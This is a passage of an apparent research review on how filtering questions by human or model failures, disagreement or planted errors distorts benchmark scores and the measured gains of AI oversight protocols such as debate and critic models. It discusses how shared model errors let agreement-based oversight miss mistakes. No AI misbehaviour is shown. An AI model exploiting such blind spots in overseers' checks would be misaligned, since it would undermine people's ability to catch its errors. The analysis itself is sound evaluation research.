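| Hurried annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

In the first column, accuracy was highest where only the hurried annotators had chosen the distractor. The researchers had expected the opposite, because workers who see only the passage do nearly the same task as QuALITY's hurried annotators and should have been fooled by the same distractors.

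Parrish and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their workers had 90 seconds instead of 45 and two options instead of four, which made the task easier. They add that these changes do not explain why these questions were the easiest.

The drop from four options to two cannot explain much of the improvement on these questions. At least three of five hurried annotators had picked the distractor, so even if all the others had chosen the correct answer with only two options, accuracy would have been at most 40%, compared with the new workers' 70%.

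Extra time may account for some of the remaining 30 points. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference overall, though time mattered most for workers who saw only the passage. They did not try 45 seconds. After each question, the workers also learned whether they were right, and their accuracy rose by about 4 points with practice.

Regression to the mean, which Parrish and colleagues do not mention, could account for a large part of this. Hurried annotators were right 48.2% of the time across QuALITY. If their errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, about 17% chose each one, so among annotators who chose either the correct answer or a given distractor, 74% were right (48 out of 65). New hurried readers given only those two options should do about as well if the original annotators had converged on the distractor purely by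 luck, but should be right 40% of the time or less if it was truly as tempting as it had looked. The observed 70% is much closer to the first case, although the extra time and practice must explain some of it.

But regression alone can only shrink the expected difference between the groups, not reverse it. The difference can reverse only if the careful readers' opinion predicts more accurately than the hurried annotators' choices which distractors will tempt a new reader. The careful readers did not favour the distractors in the first row, so if the hurried annotators' choices were mostly noise, these distractors would be the weakest of the three groups.

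The last row does not fit this account. Distractors that both groups of readers chose should be at least as tempting as those that only the careful readers chose, but accuracy was higher with the distractors both groups chose (68.0%, against 62.5%). Parrish and colleagues do not report how many questions were in each question group. If the smaller ones had a few hundred each, as the size of the released dataset suggests, chance would not usually produce a gap of 5.5 points. Giving the same two-option questions to new readers for 45 seconds would separate regression from the effect of extra time.

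### What unanimous validators guarantee

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. Because this filter is stricter than the one for HARD questions, Khan and colleagues treat the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues found on HARD questions as a lower bound for people who have read the story. They don't assume that a new careful reader would be right almost every time.

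Perfect scores regress toward the average, just as poor ones do. Suppose careful readers are right 89% of the time on HARD questions, and that this average counts as much as two to five extra answers about each question. By the formula from the previous section, a question that all three readers got right has an expected accuracy of 93% to 96%, and one that all five readers got right has an expected accuracy of about 95% to 97%. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the questions had only three careful readers.

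Requiring unanimity also doesn't filter out errors that all the readers share. The careful readers' votes largely determine the answer key, so if they all misread a passage the same way, their wrong answer becomes the key and the question passes the filter. New readers of the same kind would then agree with that wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues checked their questions by asking the debaters, who had studied the story closely, how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards or chose "incorrect" another 3% of the time. Assuming a 50% chance of a correct answer in the ambiguous cases, they put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. They note that the true ceiling may be higher, because a debater can sometimes tell which answer the question writer intended even while disagreeing with it. A model judge given the whole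 story also scored 92.5% on Khan and colleagues' filtered questions, though some of its errors may be due to the model rather than the questions.

Khan and colleagues' human test gives a more favourable result. When they pooled the verdicts of up to six judges who had read debates on the same question, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so the ceiling on those 47 questions must be at least that high. Besides unanimity among three readers, the questions had passed other checks, including agreement with the writer and a manual review. These probably removed some questions that unanimity alone would have let through.

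The assumed ceiling affects how good a debate result looks. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time, which is 16 points below a ceiling of 100% and 8.5 points below a ceiling of 92.5%. Some of the errors were not the judges' fault, since 13% of wrong verdicts in human debates involved a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer.

### GPQA and its human scores

GPQA applies a similar two-part test to graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts in the relevant field and three skilled people from other fields tried each question. The non-experts could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, the experts were right 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

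GPQA reports that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged or described their own mistake in their explanation. Counting those cases as agreement raises the expert figure to 74%. Both figures describe the questions before filtering. GPQA treats the remaining 26% as an upper limit on the share of flawed questions, since some experts will have been wrong without noticing.

The Diamond subset is different because its makers used the same experts' answers to choose the questions. They included questions that both experts got right, and also questions that one expert got right and the other missed through a clear mistake. If they had included only the first kind, the experts' accuracy on Diamond would have to be 100%. It is 81.3% according to labindex, an online catalogue of AI tests. If at least one expert was right on every question, about 37% of the questions were of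 the second kind.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes later recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for the release of its o1 model. They scored just under 70%, about 11 points below the original experts, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

A fall in the expert score was to be expected, because the original experts' answers had helped select the questions and there were only two per question. The new experts may also have differed in specialism, pay or effort, and nobody has separated these causes. The choice of human score still affects whether a model appears to surpass experts. OpenAI announced that o1, at 78%, was the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. Its score was higher than that of the experts OpenAI had recruited, but lower than the 81.3% scored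 by the experts whose answers had helped select the questions.

When questions are chosen because one group missed them, a new group should score higher. Diamond admits only questions that most of the three non-experts missed, so the original non-experts cannot have scored above 33%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that newer participants chose the first option in 38.2% of 513 answers to Diamond questions. The interface always listed the correct answer first, so their accuracy was also 38.2%.

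The study treats the figure as a sign of position bias because participants chose the first option only 20.9% of the time on other tests. The simpler explanation is that people often chose the first option on GPQA because it was correct. Regression to the mean could raise accuracy to at most 34%, the non-experts' average on the unfiltered questions, so some of the rise must come from differences between the groups, the correct answer's fixed position or chance. Using the original non-experts' Diamond score as a baseline for judges like these would still overstate the gain by at least 5 points.

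The answer key can be wrong even when the experts agree. The GPQA paper estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound, and says the share is probably near the top of that range because two experts will seldom reach the same wrong answer. According to labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on an option that the key counts as wrong. The key could be wrong on these questions, or the options could be distractors that misled the stronger models as intended.

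The filter for GPQA selected questions that were at first too hard for any available model to act as the expert in oversight experiments. Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA when GPT-4 answered less than 40% of the questions correctly, and their impression was that the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI has retired the test because the leading models score so close to the maximum. There is now a wide gap on Diamond between a model acting as the expert and a human judge from another field, but almost none between two leading models. A judge who always trusted the model would score about 95% without any oversight.

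### Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

When the judge is a model, a filter based on human errors creates room for improvement only if the model finds the same questions hard. Models did worse on QuALITY's HARD questions. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained scored 46.1% on them and 55.4% on the full test set, which implies about 64% on the rest.

Other tests show a much weaker link. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from many models' answers using item response theory, a statistical method that rates questions and respondents together based on which answers were right. These estimates had little or no positive correlation with several human measures of difficulty on most datasets. The correlation was weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and absent or negative for most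 measures on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Competition mathematics falls in between. *RIDE* (2025) compared people's difficulty ratings of problems with the average accuracy of 35 models and found a rank correlation of −0.52. Models generally did worse on problems that people rated harder, but there were many exceptions.

Part of the disagreement comes from how human difficulty is measured. QuALITY's label is based on people's actual errors, while the mathematics ratings are opinions about how hard a problem is. Noise also weakens any correlation. If five people answer each question in the Beta(2,2) pool from the previous section, even a model whose true difficulties matched theirs exactly would show a correlation of only about 0.75. That much noise cannot completely hide a strong relationship, so the MMLU-Pro results probably reflect a real difference between people and models.

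Agreement between people and language models about what is difficult is easier to find for whole tasks than for single questions. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found a rank correlation of 0.52 between their average scores. A researcher could use such a result to pick a difficult subject for an experiment, but it gives little support for picking individual questions within that subject.

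If human and model difficulty are unrelated in some pool, selecting questions that people find hard gives a model judge questions that are no harder for it than a random sample. The selection would then not create the intended room for improvement or bias the gain through difficulty, though it could still change the mix of subjects or increase the share of wrong answer keys. Khan and colleagues' model judges had plenty of room to improve because they could not see the story, and their unaided accuracy of 48% was at chance. In an experiment that hides nothing from the judge, human difficulty labels cannot replace a measurement of the model judge's own baseline.

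Researchers also cannot rely on a model to predict which questions people will miss. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English test and the SAT. The models' ratings clustered at the easy end and agreed with one another more than with students' results, and larger models were not reliably better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) also found that more capable models rated most questions on a reading and writing test as easy. GPT-4.1, the best language model it tried, scored 0.578 for agreement with the real difficulty levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained for this task, scored 0.625.

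## Questions chosen because models get them wrong

Paying people to try every draft question is slow and expensive, so many test makers use models instead. In adversarial filtering, they run one or more models on a pool of questions, check the answers against a key and keep the questions that the models get wrong. TruthfulQA uses a variant in which people write new questions designed to make a model answer wrongly.

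When a test maker uses several models to filter questions, the number of models that must fail a question strongly affects how many questions remain. Keeping every question that at least one model misses removes only the easiest ones, while keeping only those that every model misses may remove most of the pool.

### Why the filtering model loses most

Some causes of a model's mistakes also affect other models, such as a question that requires a long chain of reasoning or has a wrong answer key. Others are particular to that model, such as a gap in its training data or bad luck on one attempt. Choosing questions that one model got wrong selects for both kinds of cause. An unrelated model faces only the shared causes, while a closely related one probably has some of the same gaps.

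Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 items wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. If an experimenter keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, A will score 0% on the resulting test and B will score 50%, even though they are equally accurate on the full set.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this penalty with 18 language models, all tiny by current standards. Their filter, an algorithm called AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the test items, removes the items that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They filtered four tests of language understanding with each model in turn, then tested separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 on the remaining items.

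Stronger filtering models lowered all scores. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model also fell several places in the ranking when it shared a pretrained model with the filter, and none rose. On some tests, scores were close together just above chance, so rankings were bound to be unstable. But random movement would have raised some models in the middle of the ranking. The tested versions were fine-tuned separately from the filter, so the weaknesses they shared with it probably came from pretraining.

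Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool particular models. The target in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Most models later scored at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring such a test's difficulty with the models used to choose its questions.

The penalty looks smaller when researchers select whole topics instead of single items. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) searched about 3,000 topics for those that translation systems handle worst. The ten hardest topics for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average difficulty rank of 31 for Gemma 3 and 10 for Google Translate. The average would be 5.5 if the systems had the same ten hardest topics. A topic's score is averaged over many texts, which removes much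 of the luck that affects single items. All three systems also come from Google, so they may share more weaknesses than systems from different companies.

### A direct test with one model left out

A more recent paper, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), measured how well this kind of selection carries over to models not used in the selection. (This is a different team from the one that studied self-correction.) The team built a four-option test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, covering subjects such as food, transport rules and public figures. They tested seven models with downloadable weights on 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one model answered incorrectly.

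The team then repeated the selection with six of the models and tested the seventh on the selected items. The table gives scores for the six models whose results the team reports. The last column, which the team did not calculate, shows how much a model's score drops when its own failures also help select the items.

| Model | All items | Selected by the other six | Selected by all seven | Cost of own failures |
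|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 points |
| Nemotron Super | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 points |

An item that a model answered correctly can enter the test only if some other model missed it. Counting a model's own failures therefore adds only the items that it alone missed. Counting Llama 3.3's failures added 191 such items, which raised the selection from 1,505 to 1,696. Counting Mistral Large's failures added only 17.

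Most of the drop in scores remained when the tested model had no part in the selection. Scores still fell by 8.5 to 15.1 points, so the kept items really were harder for these models. Including the tested model in the selection lowered its score only slightly more, because seven models shared the selection and a single failure was enough to keep an item. If the filter had used only one model, that model's score would have fallen to zero.

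Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in selecting or writing the questions. Its score fell from 72.0% on all the questions to 59.0% on the selected ones, which moved it from 1.2 points below the seven models' average to 1.1 points above. The table implies a shift of about 2 points for a model whose own failures were not used to select the questions, but the margin of error on Qwen's score is about as large.

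Gemma 4 led Qwen by 1.9 points on the full set, but the two tied on the selected questions. The team cites this tie as evidence that selection preserves rankings. However, selecting questions that Gemma 4 got wrong lowered its score by 2.3 points, which is enough to explain the lost lead.

The researchers describe the bias for mid-ranking models as near zero because four of the left-out models scored within 3 points of the other six models' average on the selected items. The two strongest models scored above that average, Gemma 4 by about 5 points and Mistral Large by about 21. This comparison mixes the effect of selection with differences in ability. For example, Gemma 3 matched the others' average exactly on the selected items but was about 3.6 points below their average on the full set. The researchers also say that the left-out models keep the same order as on the full set, but their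 figures show Nemotron and Gemma 3 swapping places, though by only 0.2 points.

Even with Gemma 4 left out, the answers of its relative Gemma 3 still affect which items are chosen, so the experiment does not show how an unrelated model would compare. It also can't distinguish hard items from items with wrong answer keys. A wrong key counts against every model that gives the right answer, so the difficulty of these items would seem to carry over to new models very well.

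The calibration did not last. The team fixed its set of seven models on 24 August 2026, when they scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected items. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. Some of these 22 were newer than the original seven, but others may have been stronger from the start, because the team had used only open-weight models to select the items.

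Researchers can also select a test's hard questions using the same models they then score, and report no such check. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on traditional Chinese medicine for *LingLanMedBench*, then put the 400 hardest of roughly 2,000 items in each of 13 subtasks into a "hard" subset. The best overall score was 51.1 on the full test and 31.9 on the hard subsets. With 14 models, one model's chance errors have limited influence on which items count as hard. But the difficulty score is also higher for items on which the models disagree, and the 19-point drop does not show how much harder the subsets would be for a new model.

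### Two exams built from model failures

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is the best-known test built by adversarial filtering. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited specialists to write questions at the edge of human knowledge. The specialists made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would get wrong. About 13,000 succeeded and went on to human review, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

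Early models scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores were "partially by design", because the filter had removed questions that existing models could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

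Part of that rise would have happened without any progress, because choosing questions that the filtering models got wrong lowered those models' scores in a way that does not apply to a new model. Scores on the final questions are not enough to measure this part, but a comparison of old and new models on a random sample of all the attempts, including the discarded ones, would show it. Still, a rise from single figures to 74% is far larger than anything in the OpenTWBench table, and most of it surely reflects better models.

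Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used model failures for the opposite purpose, to find questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Five models answered each candidate "seed" question four times each, and at least one of those 20 answers had to be wrong. People also had to be able to solve the seed without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd. Kelly and colleagues then built families of four related questions from the seeds, 544 questions in all.

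Requiring at least one wrong answer in 20 is a weak filter. If every model has a 2% chance of error on each attempt, a question still has a 33% chance of passing (1 − 0.98²⁰). So it is unsurprising that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the final questions correctly on a single try. The five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, the kind of reliability Kelly and colleagues set out to measure.

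These questions would be a poor choice for testing whether debate helps a human judge. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people would get right, so a judge would score close to 100% without help. A question that models get wrong is useful for this test only if the unaided judge would also get it wrong.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

Filters for difficulty let wrong answer keys through, and a short calculation shows how large their share can become.

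Let *e* be the share of wrong keys in the pool and *a* the model's accuracy on correctly keyed items. Assume for now that the model never gives the wrong answer that a faulty key demands. The model will then appear to fail all of the wrongly keyed items, which make up *e* of the pool, and a fraction 1 − *a* of the rest. The share of wrong keys among its apparent failures is

*e* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

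The table applies this formula to a pool of 1,000 items in which 5% of the keys are wrong.

| Accuracy on correctly keyed items | Wrong keys kept | Real failures kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 475 | 10% |
| 80% | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| 90% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 95% | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| 98% | 50 | 19 | 72% |

The same pool of questions becomes a worse test as models improve, because there are fewer real failures but just as many wrong answer keys. Keeping only questions that several models get wrong has a similar effect, because it removes every correctly keyed question that any of the models answers correctly, but removes a wrongly keyed question only if one of them happens to match the key.

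Models sometimes match a wrong answer key, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question writer. If they matched the key on a quarter of the wrongly keyed questions, the last figure in the table would fall from 72% to 66%.

A filter that keeps a fraction *f* of the pool can multiply the share of wrong keys by at most 1 ÷ *f*, regardless of any model's accuracy. OpenTWBench kept 64% of its items, so its filter could have raised the share by a factor of up to 1.6. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam passed about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so it could have raised the share by a factor of up to 5.4.

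Writing questions to stump a model also favors questions whose reference answers are wrong. A question with a correct reference answer may need several drafts before the model gets it wrong. If the reference answer is wrong, the model is likely to "fail" on the first draft, and the writer may take this as a sign that the question is good.

The experiments by Phang and colleagues fit this account. Two of their tests had labels from five annotators per item, and filtering with stronger models left items on which the annotators agreed less. Agreement was consistently high on the easy items that the algorithm removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, any of which would lower agreement.

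Automatic scoring can cause the same problem without an answer key. Xu and colleagues scored translations with two automatic metrics and ran a long search for texts whose translations scored badly on one of them, MetricX. As the search continued, the difficulty of the selected topics rose from 17.3 to 20.1 by MetricX but fell slightly, from 6.5 to 5.7, by the other metric. The search had begun to find texts whose translations MetricX scored badly for reasons other than poor translation.

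### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and found rates of 18% to 25%, depending on how it counted disagreement between experts.

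*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions (95% interval roughly 10% to 25%). Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles that the question does not give. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

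Even a small share of wrong answers among the original 70,000 attempts could have produced these rates. If every wrong answer passed the filter, and reviewers then rejected good and bad questions at the same rate, wrong answers in 3% to 5% of the attempts would produce a final rate of 16% to 29%. The true starting share was probably higher, since the reviewers must have caught some errors. Nobody has measured that share, so these rates cannot confirm the formula directly.

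Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, checks by models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions did not necessarily have wrong answer keys. Many revisions may have corrected the wording or the worked solution, and the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle.

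Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. So models had probably been losing marks on about a third of these faulty questions for answers that the corrected test accepts, though clearer wording may also have made some questions easier. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faulty questions, which could have biased their corrections towards the answers models already gave.

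Filtering the exam again today would work badly even if only a moderate share of its answer keys were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 fails about 26% of the exam. If 16% of all keys are wrong, as in the physics audit, and the model never matches a wrong key, about 62% of its apparent failures are errors in the key. An experimenter who kept those failures as "questions beyond the best model" would then have a test made up mostly of questions with wrong keys.

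If 29% of the whole exam's keyed answers were wrong, as in biology and chemistry, and models never gave those answers, no model could score above 71%. Fable has scored 74.2%, so either the other subjects have a lower error rate, or models sometimes give the keyed answer even when it is wrong or misleading.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. This score is not comparable with Fable's because the model and the questions both differ, but it suggests that a carefully checked test can still leave models plenty of room to improve.

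### What a wrong key does to a protocol

When the answer key is wrong, a judge who finds the truth loses marks. This lowers the highest accuracy a judge could reach and can shrink the measured gain.

Let *w* be the share of wrong keys among the kept items and *G* the true gain, meaning the rise in how often the judge picks the answer that is actually right. Suppose that each item has *k* options, that the right answer is always one of them, and that the judge's errors fall evenly on the others. If the protocol works equally well on both kinds of item, it raises measured accuracy by *G* on the correctly keyed items. On the wrongly keyed ones it lowers measured accuracy by *G* ÷ (*k* − 1), because the judge now picks the keyed answer less often. Together,

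measured gain = *G* × (1 − *wk* ÷ (*k* − 1)).

The table shows the result for a protocol with a true gain of 20 points.

| Share of wrong keys | Highest possible accuracy | Measured gain, two options | Measured gain, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 18.0 points | 18.7 points |
| 16% | 84% | 13.6 points | 15.7 points |
| 34% | 66% | 6.4 points | 10.9 points |
| 72% | 28% | −8.8 points | 0.8 points |

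When questions have two options and 72% of the answer keys are wrong, a good protocol looks harmful. The measured difference between debate and consultancy shrinks by the same factor. Debate can still score higher as long as fewer than half of the keys are wrong, but the smaller difference is easier to miss in a small experiment.

Debates usually present the keyed answer and one distractor. If the key is wrong, the distractor may be wrong too, and then neither side can argue for the correct answer. Such questions probably contribute little gain or loss, so the measured gain falls towards *G* × (1 − *w*) but does not turn negative.

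Wrong answer keys also affect experiments with critics, in which one model points out mistakes in another's work. If the key is wrong, a critic that accepts correct work appears to have missed an error, and a critic that correctly objects to work matching the key appears to have raised a false alarm. Elasky and colleagues used problems checked by a program, which reduces this risk, although a program's tests can also be incomplete.

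### Filtering on the judge's failures or the expert's

Even with perfect answer keys, a filter can make a worthless protocol look excellent. In the earlier example, two models each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and both get the same 100 items wrong. Suppose model A is the judge, model B is the expert, and the protocol is OpenTrust, in which the judge copies the expert's answer.

| Items used | Judge alone | Judge copying the expert | Gain |
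|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| The judge's 200 failures | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| The expert's 200 failures | 50% | 0% | −50 points |

The expert is no more accurate than the judge overall, but the filter keeps the questions that only the expert answers correctly and drops the 100 that only the judge answers correctly, where following the expert would make the judge's answers worse. This effect does not depend on regression to the mean, because it would appear even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question. Measuring the baseline again would not remove it, because the judge would still fail all the selected questions.

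The 50-point gain holds for the questions the judge gets wrong, but it does not show that the expert is generally more capable than the judge. In practice, an overseer does not know in advance which questions it will get wrong, so it will also use the protocol on questions it would get right.

Keeping only the questions that the expert gets wrong creates the opposite problem, because any benefit then has to come from the judge or from another model acting as critic. This can be a sensible way to test whether a judge resists a mistaken expert, but it leaves out the cases where the expert is right and the judge needs its help.

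An experimenter can avoid favouring either side by filtering questions with a third model that is related to neither. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that questions selected this way will still be harder for both. But the filter would not remove questions with wrong answer keys, and shared weaknesses are hard to rule out when developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Planting errors instead

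An experimenter can test whether a judge or critic catches mistakes by planting errors in correct work instead of collecting natural failures. This avoids the problem of wrong answer keys, because the experimenter knows what was changed.

OpenTWBench did this while checking its draft questions. It first used a panel of three model judges, all of which had to approve an item. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the items, so the third, which approved 36%, made nearly all the decisions. OpenTWBench then gave ten candidate judges items with planted faults, including wrong answer keys and facts that the source text did not support. Every competent candidate caught all the faults.

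A judge that catches every planted fault may still miss natural ones, which may be subtler. The judge the team chose later rejected 256 of 2,939 real drafts because the source text did not support the keyed answer. Without an independent check of the drafts it accepted, nobody knows how many faults it missed.

A screening step can miss many natural faults, as the team found with a second, much larger test. An automatic rule removed 6,113 exam questions that could not be answered without a missing figure, and the team considered the problem solved. A later review of every subject found another 2,180 unusable questions, most with the same fault. The team had checked the rule for questions it wrongly removed but not for questions it wrongly kept, and finding those meant reviewing the questions again.

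## Questions chosen because models disagree

An overseer without an answer key cannot tell which of an expert's answers are wrong, but can see when two experts disagree. Disagreement is therefore a practical signal for when to use an oversight protocol, and some researchers test protocols only on disputed questions. To calculate the gain on all questions from the gain on disputed ones, one has to know how often the experts disagree and what happens when they agree.

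### From disputed questions to the whole pool

Every question is either disputed or not, so

overall gain = P(disagree) × gain on disputed items + P(agree) × gain on the rest.

Suppose a protocol adds 13 points on disputed items, which make up 30% of the pool. If nothing changes on the other 70%, the overall gain is 0.30 × 13 = 3.9 points.

If the overseer runs the protocol only on disputed questions and otherwise accepts the agreed answer, switching protocols changes nothing on the agreed questions, and the last term is zero. If the overseer runs the protocol on every question, the last term could be positive or negative. For example, a debate on an agreed question requires one expert to argue for an answer that neither expert gave, which might mislead a judge who would have accepted the agreed answer.

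Experts can also disagree when both are wrong. The table shows a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions.

| Experts' answers | Questions | Visible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | No |
| Only one right | 250 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | No |

The overseer sees 310 disputes. In 60 of them neither expert is right, so choosing between their answers cannot give a correct one. The 90 shared errors never trigger the protocol. An overseer who trusts agreement will accept 690 answers, and 13% of those will be wrong.

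### Errors that models share

Different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer keys inflate these figures somewhat, because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error.

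Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

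similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Researchers grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both tests. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

Recent frontier models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The paper does not calculate how many errors an overseer would miss by checking only where two such models disagree, but its figures allow an estimate. If each model errs 8% of the time, both are wrong on 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%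 of items. When both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two options. About 60% of each model's errors would therefore not show up as disagreements, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker one exposes more errors but creates many more disputes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models, which were right about 66% of the time. By the same calculation, the two models would disagree on about 55% of the items the frontier model got wrong, but also on about 35% of all items, mostly because the weaker model was wrong.

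Larger panels of models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions. One of the six is doubtful, because the models gave the same quantity as the answer key but in different units.

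Even when a panel disagrees, the majority answer may be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted a correct minority.

### An experiment on 620 disputes

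Jiang and colleagues tested protocols for settling disputes between two experts. The first pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the second was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The experts answered questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. Filtering left 367 questions for the first pair and 253 for the second. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

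In the debates, each expert defended its first answer for five turns. In the new protocol, called disagreement resolution, each expert read the other's argument, identified where they differed and could then change its answer. For comparison, the judges also saw independent advice, in which both experts argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
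|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and expert pair. How far these results apply to oversight depends on the filter, which Jiang and colleagues describe in two ways. When explaining how they selected the sample, they say they kept questions on which the experts initially disagreed. Elsewhere they say that exactly one expert had to be right. The scores fit the stricter rule, since the two experts' accuracies add up to 100% on every test, apart from rounding. An overseer could filter for disagreement in real use, but would need an answer key to find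 the disputes in which one expert is right.

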